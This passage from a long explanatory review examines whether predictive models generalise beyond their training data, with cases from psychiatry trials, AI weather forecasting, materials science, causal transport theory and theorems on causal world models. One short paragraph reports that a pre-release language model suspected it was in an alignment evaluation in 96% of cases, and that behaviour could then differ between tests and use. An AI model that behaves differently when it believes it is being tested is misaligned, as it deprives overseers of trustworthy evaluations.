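| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Other definitions of improvement gave the same pattern. Random forests, which can pick up complicated interactions between predictors, also gave it but overfitted the training sample even more.

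The high within-trial accuracy in the paper's summary was measured on the training sample. Accuracy fell from 0.72 on that sample to 0.60 in cross-validation within the same trial, and to 0.54 on other trials. The first drop, of 12 points, is a measure of overfitting. Only the remaining six points can reflect differences between trials, and even that may be too many, because the team reported cross-validation scores from the same rounds it had used to choose λ and α, which can inflate those scores.

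The summary's description of the results in other trials as "no better than chance" is also slightly too strong. The average balanced accuracy across the 20 pairs was 0.54, above the 0.50 expected by chance, and some of the individual tests were imprecise. Only 24 of the older adults reached remission, so any balanced accuracy measured in that group has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. A model with a true figure of 0.60 there would often appear no better than chance. Still, an average of 0.54 would be of little use to a doctor even if it were exact.

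Chekroud and colleagues suggest three reasons for the failure. One is that the patients may have differed too much, since one diagnosis covers people at very different stages of illness. The three pairs that worked all came from the three trials of adults aged 18 and over, which fits this explanation. But those pairs didn't consistently do better when the outcome was defined in other ways, and models did little better between the most similar trials.

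The trials may also have recorded too little data, or the wrong data. For example, they had no data on patients' social circumstances, which had helped to predict outcomes in earlier work on first episodes. This would explain why the models were weak even in the trials they were built on. It explains the further drop in other trials less well, unless the missing information also differed between trials.

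The last suggestion is that outcomes depend on context, such as how a trial recruited its patients or organised their treatment. Such facts are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model fitted to one trial can't learn what difference they make. Pooling four trials hardly helps, because it supplies only four contexts. The team adds that these were carefully controlled company trials, and ordinary clinics probably differ more from one another.

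In a PsychiatryOnline interview published as *Many AI-Guided Psychosis Prediction Tools Not Much Better Than Chance* (2024), Chekroud compared small prediction studies to phase 1 drug trials, whose successes doctors know not to get excited about. The article also reports that the models "failed to break 50%" in other trials, which doesn't match the paper's average of 0.54. One modest remedy his team proposes is to build the model inside a large health system, test it on that system's later patients, and use it only there.

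### Later tests in psychiatry

The two-trial study by Coutts and colleagues, which shares two authors with Chekroud's, is the most direct response so far. Its remission models still performed well above chance when each was tested on the other trial. The design differed from Chekroud's in ways that could matter. All participants were taking an antipsychotic, the outcome was measured at three months instead of four weeks, and an inner layer of cross-validation handled the tuning, so the within-trial scores were less likely to overstate the models' performance.

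It is too early to conclude that better methods solved the problem. Two trials allow only two transfers, and three of Chekroud's 20 transfers also beat chance. Testing only those three would have given a much more favourable result.

The models' probabilities also transferred less well than their yes-or-no predictions. Coutts's team measured the average gap between the predicted probability of non-remission and how often it occurred. For the model built on established schizophrenia, the gap was 0.16 among patients with that condition and 0.23 among first-episode patients, whose risk it overestimated. We would expect this overestimate because about 70% of the patients used to fit the model failed to remit, compared with only 32% of the first-episode patients. A doctor who used the model to start clozapine above a fixed level of risk would start it too often, although the model still separates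 patients who remit from those who don't about as well as its accuracy suggests.

When the team used the same models to predict remission at 12 months in their own trials, the established-schizophrenia model still reached 66.3%, but the first-episode model fell to 57.1%.

The choice of outcome seems to matter as much as the choice of site. In *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications*, models fitted to one set of depressed patients predicted remission about as well in another country as in cross-validation, but they predicted response less well. Coutts's models of a 25% drop in symptoms also failed to transfer. Remission means ending below a fixed level of symptoms, which is more likely in any country for patients who start with mild symptoms. Response measures change from the starting point, which removes much of that advantage.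 This cannot fully explain the results, because Chekroud's models were also built to predict remission and mostly failed. Coutts's team also found that its established-schizophrenia model did best among patients with moderate initial severity, for whom the starting level helps prediction least.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Researchers can leave one kind of weather out of a weather model's training data and see how the model performs, but a psychiatric trial can't show the effect of leaving out one kind of patient. Weather models learn from decades of reconstructed past weather and then forecast the whole atmosphere a few hours at a time. On most average scores, they now match or beat the physics-based systems that meteorological services have used for half a century.

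In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, after deleting every moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, along with a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained a control version with the same amount of data removed at random but the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

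The control model did about as well as a model trained on all the data. The model trained without strong storms predicted the cyclones' paths just as well, but its predicted pressures barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in its training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all its forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for five days, so they would have indicated a moderate Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

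An ordinary test would not have revealed this. All the versions had similar accuracy on global weather and on weaker cyclones, because storms of this strength contribute almost nothing to a global average.

The model failed even though its reduced training data still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa from outside the tropics, where storms arise from different processes and have different wind patterns. But when the team removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could forecast some intense storms there, apparently by using what it had learned from the other basins. For three of the 13 storms tested in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the full model.

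*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how two learned models forecast Dubai's extreme rain of 2024 up to eight days ahead, although the amount was roughly twice the highest in that region's training data. Comparable storms had occurred elsewhere, and the models may have succeeded because their training data covered the whole world.

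### Record-breaking weather

Comparisons of learned weather models with physics-based forecasts have produced conflicting results. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every case in 2020 in which a place on land broke its own record for the month, which gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Overall, most of the learned models they examined beat the leading physics-based forecast on temperature, and all of them beat it on wind. On the records, however, the physics-based forecast was better at nearly every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by more.

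Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison is unfair. A model trained to minimise squared error predicts an average over the possible outcomes, whereas the physics-based forecast is a single simulated outcome. If there is a 30% chance of 40°C tomorrow and a 70% chance of 34°C, the best forecast by squared error is 35.8°C. This is below a local record of 38°C, even though the forecast is calculated from the correct probabilities, which include a 30% chance of breaking the record.

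The objection explains why the learned models predicted too few records, but not why their errors on records were larger. On days when the temperature reaches 40°C, the average misses by 4.2 degrees. A single outcome drawn from the same probabilities is exactly right 30% of the time and misses by six degrees otherwise, which gives a root mean squared error of 5.0, so the average is still closer. The physics-based forecast can only be more accurate on such days if it contains better information about them or predicts higher temperatures in general. The older learned models therefore probably had a real weakness in predicting records.

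Newer models that produce a range of possible outcomes don't seem to share that weakness, at least for heat. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them with the European physics-based ensemble, a set of 50 simulations, over all land in 2022. At three days ahead, the learned models scored 24% and 21% better than the ensemble at predicting whether a heat record would occur. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned models. The ensemble did worse largely because its members were too alike. A simple statistical correction reduced the share of records hotter than all its members to between 9% and 16%, but it still scored worse than the learned models at predicting records.

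It is uncertain even which events count as records, since two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022 contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records, and only 317,000 appeared in both. The learned models clearly won when scored against one reconstruction and had mixed results when scored against the other. They also did better when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with improvements of 7% to 19% for records.

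Results for cyclones are more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one of the same learned models located the storm better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. Sun's team had pointed out that a cyclone's path is mostly determined by large-scale winds, which are not rare. A model may therefore be able to forecast an extreme storm's path without extrapolating, although it must extrapolate to forecast the storm's strength.

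Of the 73 published studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, only a handful dealt explicitly with records. Those mostly favoured physics-based models, but nearly all of them tested the older kind of learned model. Together, the comparisons give little reason to think that learned models must fail on local records. Sun's experiment remains the clearest evidence of a failure to extrapolate. The versions it compared differed in their training data but not in their method, so neither the averaging problem nor the choice of reconstruction can explain the gap between them.

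### Tests that only look new

Materials scientists often test a model on a whole group of materials left out of its training data, such as every compound that contains iron. In *Building Trustworthy AI for Materials Discovery*, Amirian, Dale and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 papers and found that this was one of two typical ways to show that a model generalises. The other was to train it on theoretical calculations and test it on experimental data.

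Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, asked how hard such tests are. They ran more than 700 on three databases of calculated properties, each time leaving one element, one row or column of the periodic table, or one type of crystal symmetry out of the training data. The models mostly predicted formation energy, roughly the energy gained or lost when elements combine into a compound. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the test set's average.

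Most of the tests turned out to be easy. On one database, models were trained without any compounds of a given element and then tested on compounds of that element. A neural network scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out, and a much simpler method based on decision trees did so for 68%.

The explanation is that the models receive an element's properties, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, and by those properties iron falls between manganese and cobalt. Leaving iron out therefore creates a small gap with data on either side. A model given iron only as an arbitrary symbol would have no basis for predictions about it. A language model given text descriptions of crystals was close to that situation, and it did worst in most of the tests on new elements despite scoring well on an ordinary random split. Even with only about 1,200 structures made from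 the six elements from chromium to copper, the tree-based method scored 0.87 to 0.93 on the missing element, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

Leaving out a type of crystal symmetry was an even easier test. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so removing all the cubic crystals still leaves very similar ones in the training data, which amounts to a form of leakage.

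The models failed mainly on compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. Li and colleagues examined how the models represented the materials and found that most test materials in the easy tests lay in regions that the training data covered well, while those in the hard tests mostly lay outside. More training data or longer training helped little in the hard tests and sometimes made the predictions worse. A chemist could still have used the predictions to rank candidates, despite the poor R². The neural network consistently overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, and for oxygen the correlation was 0.9.

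A developer who reports success on a material "unlike anything in training" needs to show that the material differs from the training data in the representation the model uses. Testing a model trained on theoretical calculations against experimental results is probably more demanding, because the source of the answers changes as well as the materials.

### When accuracy inside and outside rises together

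*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that models that did best on familiar data also tended to do best on data from a new setting, in several kinds of image recognition, including satellite pictures and photographs of wildlife. The researchers plotted many models' accuracy on the original distribution against their accuracy on a shifted one, using a nonlinear scale, and the points lay close to a straight line. This relationship held largely regardless of the type of model, the amount of data and the length of training. Where it holds, a developer could choose among models without any data from the new setting. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted pictures and for a set of tissue images.

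Models that follow a line of this kind keep their ranking in a new setting, but their accuracy can change. Two models that score 90% and 95% in the setting they were built in might score 70% and 78% elsewhere.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the pattern reveals a fault in the benchmarks, at least when people use them to check whether a model relies on shortcuts. A shift in the data can expose a shortcut only if it makes the shortcut harmful, and then the models that exploit it most should do well on the original kind of data and badly on the shifted data.

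In the cow and camel example, the background rule is right on 95% of training pictures and the shape rule on 90% of pictures everywhere. Suppose that when the two disagree, a model follows the background in a share s of cases. Its accuracy in training is then 90 + 5s per cent. If the background matches in only 50% of the pictures in use, accuracy in use is 90 − 40s per cent, so a model loses eight points in use for every point it gains in training. But if the background still matches in 92% of them, accuracy in use is 90 + 2s per cent. It then rises in a straight line with accuracy in training, and the model that relies entirely on the background is the most accurate in both settings.

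Their criticism is convincing for benchmarks meant to detect shortcuts, but it doesn't make Miller's finding useless. Someone who expects a shift as mild as those in the benchmarks can reasonably choose the model that scores best in the setting it was built in, though the finding can't show that the next shift will be mild.

In Li's materials tests, models that did better on a random split generally did better on elements missing from the training data. But on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, where a good choice of model would have mattered most, the random forest came first or second despite having some of the weakest scores on the random split.

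### Problems that nobody had solved

The solution to an open mathematical problem cannot be in a model's training data, because it does not exist yet. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

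These results refute the view that learned models can only reproduce answers from their training data. It is less clear whether the problems were out of distribution. New proofs use known definitions and often known techniques, so a problem may be new in the way that iron was new to a model trained on the neighbouring elements manganese and cobalt. Combining familiar ideas may count as interpolation, but it is not a minor ability if it is enough to solve problems on which experts had made no progress.

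The manuscripts are weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on another problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says the model received about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. That rate hardly matters for a proof that a computer has checked, because the checker examines each step and the proof is correct however unusual the problem was. A psychiatrist has no such checker for a model's forecast of remission and must depend on that model's record with similar patients.

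### Models that recognise a test

Every test in this section relies on the model treating test cases as it would treat the same cases in use. That has become doubtful for language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model would have behaved differently otherwise. But if a model can tell tests from ordinary use, and its behaviour depends on the difference, then adding test cases gives a more precise estimate of its behaviour in tests, but not necessarily in ordinary use.

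## Whether a model that transfers must have learned causes

A model trained at one hospital that stays accurate at another is usually relying on something the two hospitals have in common. The causes of the outcome are an obvious candidate. Smoking damages lungs in every town, whereas a link between lung disease and a particular postcode may hold in only one. Many researchers have therefore expected models that learn causes to transfer better than those that learn correlations, and some have argued that only models that learn causes can transfer at all.

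### Graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a drawing with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose older patients are more likely to take a certain drug and less likely to recover from the illness it treats. The graph has an arrow from age to taking the drug, another from age to recovery, and a third from taking the drug to recovery.

An intervention sets a variable from outside. In the graph, it deletes the arrows into that variable and keeps the others. If a trial assigns the drug by coin toss, age no longer affects who takes it, but age and the drug both still affect recovery. Researchers write P(y | do(x)) for the probability of outcome y when someone sets the variable to x. The ordinary P(y | x) is the frequency of y among people who happen to have x.

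The two can differ a great deal. Suppose 80% of the patients in Los Angeles are young.

| | Recover without the drug | Recover with it | Choose to take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| Old | 30% | 40% | 90% |

The drug helps both groups. But only 55% of those who take it recover, compared with 59% of those who don't, because most of the takers are old. A model given only whether each patient took the drug would correctly predict a lower recovery rate for takers. If doctors then gave the drug to everyone, 80% would recover, and the model's forecast of 55% would be 25 percentage points too low.

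### Carrying an effect to another population

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers may carry an effect from an experiment in one population to another population that they can only observe. In their example, the experiment tests a drug's effect on recovery in Los Angeles, and the other population is New York, where people are older. To make what they call a selection diagram, they draw the causal graph and add a square pointing to each variable whose mechanism might differ between the cities. Each missing square is an assumption, so if no square points to recovery, the researcher is assuming that age and the drug affect recovery in the same way in both cities.

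If the cities differ only in their mix of ages, the result for New York follows from a transport formula:

Q(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) Q(z)

Here P stands for Los Angeles, Q for New York and z for an age group. The effect in New York is the sum, over the age groups, of each group's effect times its share of New Yorkers. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.30 in the young and 0.10 in the old. In Los Angeles, where 80% are young, the overall effect is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. If 30% of New Yorkers are young, the overall effect in New York is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.16.

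Reweighting for an input shift uses the same arithmetic, which demographers have used for about a century. The difficulty is justifying the assumption that the drug has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities. A difference in who chooses to take the drug does not bias the estimate, because the experiment assigned the drug at random.

Grouping people by the wrong variable can give a wrong estimate. Suppose nobody recorded age, but both cities recorded language skill, which rises with age and has no influence on recovery. In Los Angeles, a quarter of the young and all of the old are highly skilled. The drug's effect there is 0.20 among highly skilled people, half of whom are old, and 0.30 among the rest. If 77.5% of New Yorkers are highly skilled, weighting by skill gives an estimate of 0.22 for New York. But New Yorkers may be just as young as people in Los Angeles and learn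 languages earlier, in which case the true effect is 0.26. Or skill may rise with age as it does in Los Angeles, so that 70% of New Yorkers are old and the true effect is 0.16. The language scores are the same in both cases, so finding the true effect requires knowing why they differ from those in Los Angeles.

The formula also changes if the treatment alters the grouping variable. Suppose that, among people on the drug, 90% recover if a blood marker becomes normal and 40% recover if it doesn't. The marker becomes normal in 80% of those who take the drug in Los Angeles and 50% of those who take it in New York. If no other factor influences both taking the drug and the marker, these shares are the right weights, and giving everyone the drug would produce recovery rates of 80% in Los Angeles and 65% in New York.

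No formula exists, for example, when recovery itself may work differently in New York and some unrecorded factor there may influence both who takes the drug and who recovers. If 60% of takers and 40% of non-takers in New York are observed to recover, the drug might raise everyone's chances by 20 points, or it might do nothing and the takers might have been healthier to begin with. The New York data fit both explanations, and the Los Angeles experiment can't rule either out because its result may not apply in New York. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable only if the diagram and the data together determine a single answer, so this effect is not transportable.

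This theory sets out what a person must know to justify applying a finding in a new setting. It leaves open whether a model that transfers must contain that knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that inferring that it must is valid only if models can't exploit anything except causal assumptions, which is the point in dispute.

Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Causal Inference Isn't Special*, treats estimating causal effects as prediction under distribution shift. For example, an analyst sees how people who took a drug fared and predicts how everyone would fare on it. In Los Angeles only 31% of the people who took the drug are young, but weighting them to match the age mix of the whole population gives the correct recovery rate of 80%. If causal inference is one kind of transfer, other kinds may succeed for other reasons.

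### Looking for relations that stay the same

A developer who doesn't know the causal graph can look for clues in data from several settings. The relation between an outcome and the full set of its direct causes should stay the same when other things change, unless something alters how those causes produce the outcome. The relation between the outcome and its symptoms may change, for instance when a hospital buys a different testing machine.

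Suppose the severity of a disease, Y, equals a patient's exposure to a toxin, X₁, plus a random part with variance 1. A test reading, X₂, equals Y plus an error whose variance v depends on the hospital's machine. At a hospital with v = 0.25, the best prediction is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.20. Predicting from exposure alone gives an error of 1. At a second hospital with v = 1, the best prediction is 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂. The best weights differ between the hospitals, which suggests the test reading is not a stable predictor of severity.

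Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, tests many sets of features, finds the sets whose relation to the outcome is the same in every setting, and keeps only the features that belong to all of them. In the example, it keeps exposure if exposure levels differ between the two hospitals. If they don't, severity has the same distribution at both, so the empty set also passes and the method keeps no features.

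Invariant risk minimisation, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, is meant for pictures and other data that don't come as a short list of features. It fits a transformation φ of the inputs and a final predictor w that minimise the total risk over the training settings, on condition that no other final predictor applied to φ's output would do better in any of them. At the two hospitals, φ has to discard the test reading, because the best way to use it differs between them. A related method, risk extrapolation, penalises differences in risk between the settings.

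But both hospitals might have bought the same machine. The test reading would then have the same relation to severity at both, so these methods would give no reason to discard it, even if a third hospital's machine is much worse.

A stable feature also need not be a cause. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) describes predicting skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. One symptom looks different on different skin, so its relation to the disease shifts. Another symptom's relation to the disease may stay the same. Although that symptom is an effect of the disease, a predictor that uses it together with the causes is as stable as one that uses the causes alone, and more accurate.

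This case is a problem for *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026), which presents a theorem that any algorithm guaranteed to generalise to new environments must encode causal structure. The proof divides features into causal and spurious ones, and infers that a feature is causal because its relation to the outcome never changes. That inference is wrong if no environment alters how the second symptom arises. The argument shows at most that an algorithm guaranteed to generalise to every environment cannot rely on features whose relation to the outcome varies between environments.

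Hidden common causes create another difficulty, which *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes as widespread. Suppose that clinics with sicker patients give higher doses of a drug. Three clinics have average doses of 1, 3 and 5, and their patients' average health scores are 15, 13 and 11. Within each clinic, an extra unit of the drug raises a patient's score by 1. If doses vary little within clinics, a line fitted to all the patients falls by almost 1 point per unit, as if the drug were harmful. If the pattern continues at a new clinic with an average dose of 7, a patient on a dose of 8 will score 10, but the line predicts about 8.

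A model that also receives the clinic's average dose, m, can learn the rule 16 + x − 2m, which gives 10. Other patients' doses don't cause this patient's recovery, but their average indicates how sick the clinic's patients tend to be. In a similar simulation, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression got the direction wrong, and that invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation behaved similarly. Adding summaries of each setting's inputs corrected the direction.

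### What Richens and Everitt proved

Richens and Everitt start from how well a system performs and derive what information its behaviour must contain. They call the system an agent, but a predictive model counts, since choosing an output is a decision. The agent's regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best achievable score in the same setting. Their argument has four main premises:

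1. The agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score. A forecast of remission meets this condition unless doctors act on it.
2. The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities. Otherwise one fixed answer would do everywhere.
3. The agent knows what has changed, and its regret is at most δ after every local intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a fixed rule, such as setting it to a constant, adding 2 to it or swapping yes and no.
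4. The environment is not one of a negligible set of finely balanced exceptions. For example, a cause might change the spread of an outcome without changing its average, and so never affect the best decision.

If δ is zero, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph and probabilities of everything that influences its score. If δ is small, they determine an approximate causal model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

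An agent's decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent bets on whether Y will be 1 or 0 and scores a point if it is right. If an experimenter sets X to 1, Y is 1 with probability 0.8. The experimenter announces that with probability p they will set X to 1, and otherwise they will set Y to 0. The chance that Y is 1 is then 0.8p, so an optimal agent bets on 1 only when p exceeds 0.625. The experimenter can recover the probability of 0.8 from that switching point by calculating 1/(2 × 0.625). If Y caused X instead, setting X would leave Y at its usual rate of, say, 0.6, and the agent would switch at 0.833. The experimenter can therefore tell from the agent's bets on Y whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

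An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 may switch slightly too early or too late, which puts the experimenter's estimate between 0.76 and 0.84. With a regret of up to 0.10, the range is 0.73 to 0.89. Above a regret of about 0.14, an agent could place identical bets in both worlds, and the experimenter could not tell which way the arrow points. The Alignment Forum's *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains how similar reasoning extends to the causes of X, to their causes, and so on.

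The third premise is very strong, because an agent that responds correctly to every announced intervention seems close to having a causal model already. Richens and Everitt accept that the best decisions are answers to a kind of causal question. But they find it surprising that answers about a single decision reveal all the relations upstream of it, including those between variables the agent never observes. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them and must assess their risks by knowing how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

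Accuracy under a few shifts is very little evidence that a model has learned causes. The remission model fitted to established schizophrenia kept some accuracy in one other trial, but the theorem requires robustness to countless changes. That accuracy also doesn't establish low regret, because nobody knows how accurate the best possible model would be in that trial. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer interventions would still reveal some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't establish how much.

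A model can also pass a limited test of this kind even if nothing in its fitting concerned causes. Suppose X causes Y, nothing else influences both, and a model applies the frequencies P(y | x) from its training data. It will stay optimal whenever someone changes X, and its outputs will match the true causal effect. But the same data could have come from a world where Y causes X, and the fitting would then have produced the same model. "Must have learned a causal model" here means that an observer can compute the causal facts from the agent's decisions if the premises hold. It does not cover how the agent stores or uses those facts.

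Later work relaxes some of the premises. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions change their environment, such as a robot in a factory. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes of environment with changes of goal. Their agent sees the whole state of its environment and pursues goals made up of as many as n steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices then determine the probability p that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

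√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n = 51 and about 0.05 when n = 201. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not have learned these probabilities.

Handling new goals also requires less causal knowledge than handling new environments. If two parts of the state change together at every step, an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which one influences the other. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends the result to agents whose regret is low on average but not necessarily in the worst case. This version doesn't in general identify causal relations between parts of the state at the same step either.

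### Comparisons of causal and ordinary predictors

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared methods designed for transfer, including invariant risk minimisation and risk extrapolation, on several image datasets. None consistently beat ordinary training on the pooled data.

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether predicting from causes helps a model transfer. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as different groups of people. They used published research and expert advice to sort each task's features by their causal relation to the outcome. In the diabetes task, they classed education and past smoking as clear causes, obesity and diet as arguable causes because people change their habits after a diagnosis, and high blood pressure as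 a consequence. They then trained about 42,000 models on different sets of features.

In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the best accuracy in both the old and the new domains, up to sampling error. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common answer. Restricting models to clear causes didn't reduce the drop in accuracy in new domains, except in a hospital mortality task, where it did so because the restricted models predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such features. The special causal methods never improved on ordinary models given the arguable causes. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt applied it.

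In a task that involved predicting whether pupils would answer questions correctly, leaving out the skill that a question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new domains. This was the oddest result, because the skill tested is almost certainly a cause of whether pupils answer correctly.

However, the restriction to clear causes was severe. In two hospital tasks, only five of the 7,491 features counted as clear causes. *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation by Reddy's group, compares the accuracy of the same three kinds of feature set in new domains and shows how much this restriction matters.

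| Method | Clear causes | Arguable causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For the decision trees, nearly all of the improvement came from adding features that may well be causes, so the comparison is strong evidence against using only the causes one is sure of, but much weaker evidence that non-causes help. The five tasks with known consequences are better evidence that non-causes help. Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that additional features can substitute for hidden common causes, as the average dose did in the clinic example.

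In the simulated environments of *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), giving a model the correct causal graph brought no direct gain when the model could observe everything. The graph did help when the model could observe only part of the environment, and when the layout changed.

### How the theorem and the evidence can both be right

Richens and Everitt's theorem is about agents that do nearly as well as possible after every intervention, whereas the experiments measured performance after a few naturally occurring shifts. Nastl and Hardt say their findings are consistent with causal theory, but show that its assumptions probably don't hold in data of this kind. A causal model also includes the symptoms and how they arise, not just the causes, so someone who has one can keep using symptoms after a change.

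In the exposure and test example, a developer fits models at the hospital where the test error has variance 0.25, and a new hospital uses them. The table gives the mean squared error at the new hospital.

| Variance of the test error at the new hospital | Exposure only | Both features, old weights | Both features, weights adjusted to the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
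| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.75 |

The error of the model that uses only the cause varies least, and the limit on its error holds however bad the new machine is. But it predicts worse than the ordinary model until the variance reaches six times its original value. Similarly, in Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only after a strong shift. The last column shows what an agent could achieve if it knew the causal model and the new machine's accuracy, as the theorem requires. This agent never does worse than either model, and it uses the test reading throughout.

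An ordinary model also loses nothing by ignoring causes under some shifts. Under a pure input shift, the best classifier that uses all the features is the same in both domains. Nastl and Hardt suggest this is one reason for the success of ordinary models, which can often get close to the best classifier when there are few features.

Usually nobody knows beforehand how large the shift will be. Kostin and colleagues studied how much a few labelled cases from the new setting can help choose between candidate models, each built on features that might be stable. If the best candidate's risk is lower than the others' by Δ, the number of cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, given enough data from the old setting and a limited change in the inputs. When Δ is too small for the sample size, no method can reliably exploit the difference. For linear models, they show that large shifts create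 large differences in risk, so partial causal knowledge helps most when the new setting is very different from the old one.

Some of the largest distribution shifts come from decisions about how to use the model. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal methods may be useful for predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital. Asthmatic patients in the hospital data had a low risk of death because they were treated aggressively, so an asthmatic patient at home would have the same low risk only with the same treatment.

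## Whether accurate prediction shows that the mechanism was found

People often conclude from a model's accuracy that it has captured how a system works. Richens and Everitt's theorems need much stronger premises than this everyday inference, which relies on accuracy alone:

1. The model predicts new cases very accurately.
2. If it had not captured the mechanism behind those cases, its accuracy would be an extraordinary coincidence.
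3. Extraordinary coincidences are rare.
4. So the model has probably captured the mechanism.

Philosophers of science use a similar argument, often called the no-miracles argument, to defend belief in things nobody can see directly, such as electrons. The argument is strongest when precise predictions succeed across varied cases, because luck is then very unlikely to explain their success.

A model can predict accurately, and not by luck, without having found the mechanism. If the mechanism produces a regular pattern, the model may learn only that pattern. Its predictions are then accurate because the mechanism keeps producing the pattern, even though the model contains no account of the mechanism.

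### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. He also found that the square of a planet's year equals the cube of its average distance from the sun, if Earth's year and distance are the units. Uranus, which astronomers discovered in 1781, is about 19.2 times as far from the sun as Earth. Kepler's rule doesn't include forces, but it correctly gives Uranus a year of 19.2^1.5, or about 84 Earth years.

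Isaac Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For a small planet in a circular orbit around a star of mass M, the law implies that the length T of the planet's year satisfies T² = 4π²r³/(GM). Kepler's rule therefore follows from Newton's law, but only for stars as heavy as the sun. At Earth's distance from a star twice as heavy, a year would last 365/√2, or about 258 days. Kepler's rule still gives 365, and correct predictions about the sun's planets, however many, would not reveal this error.

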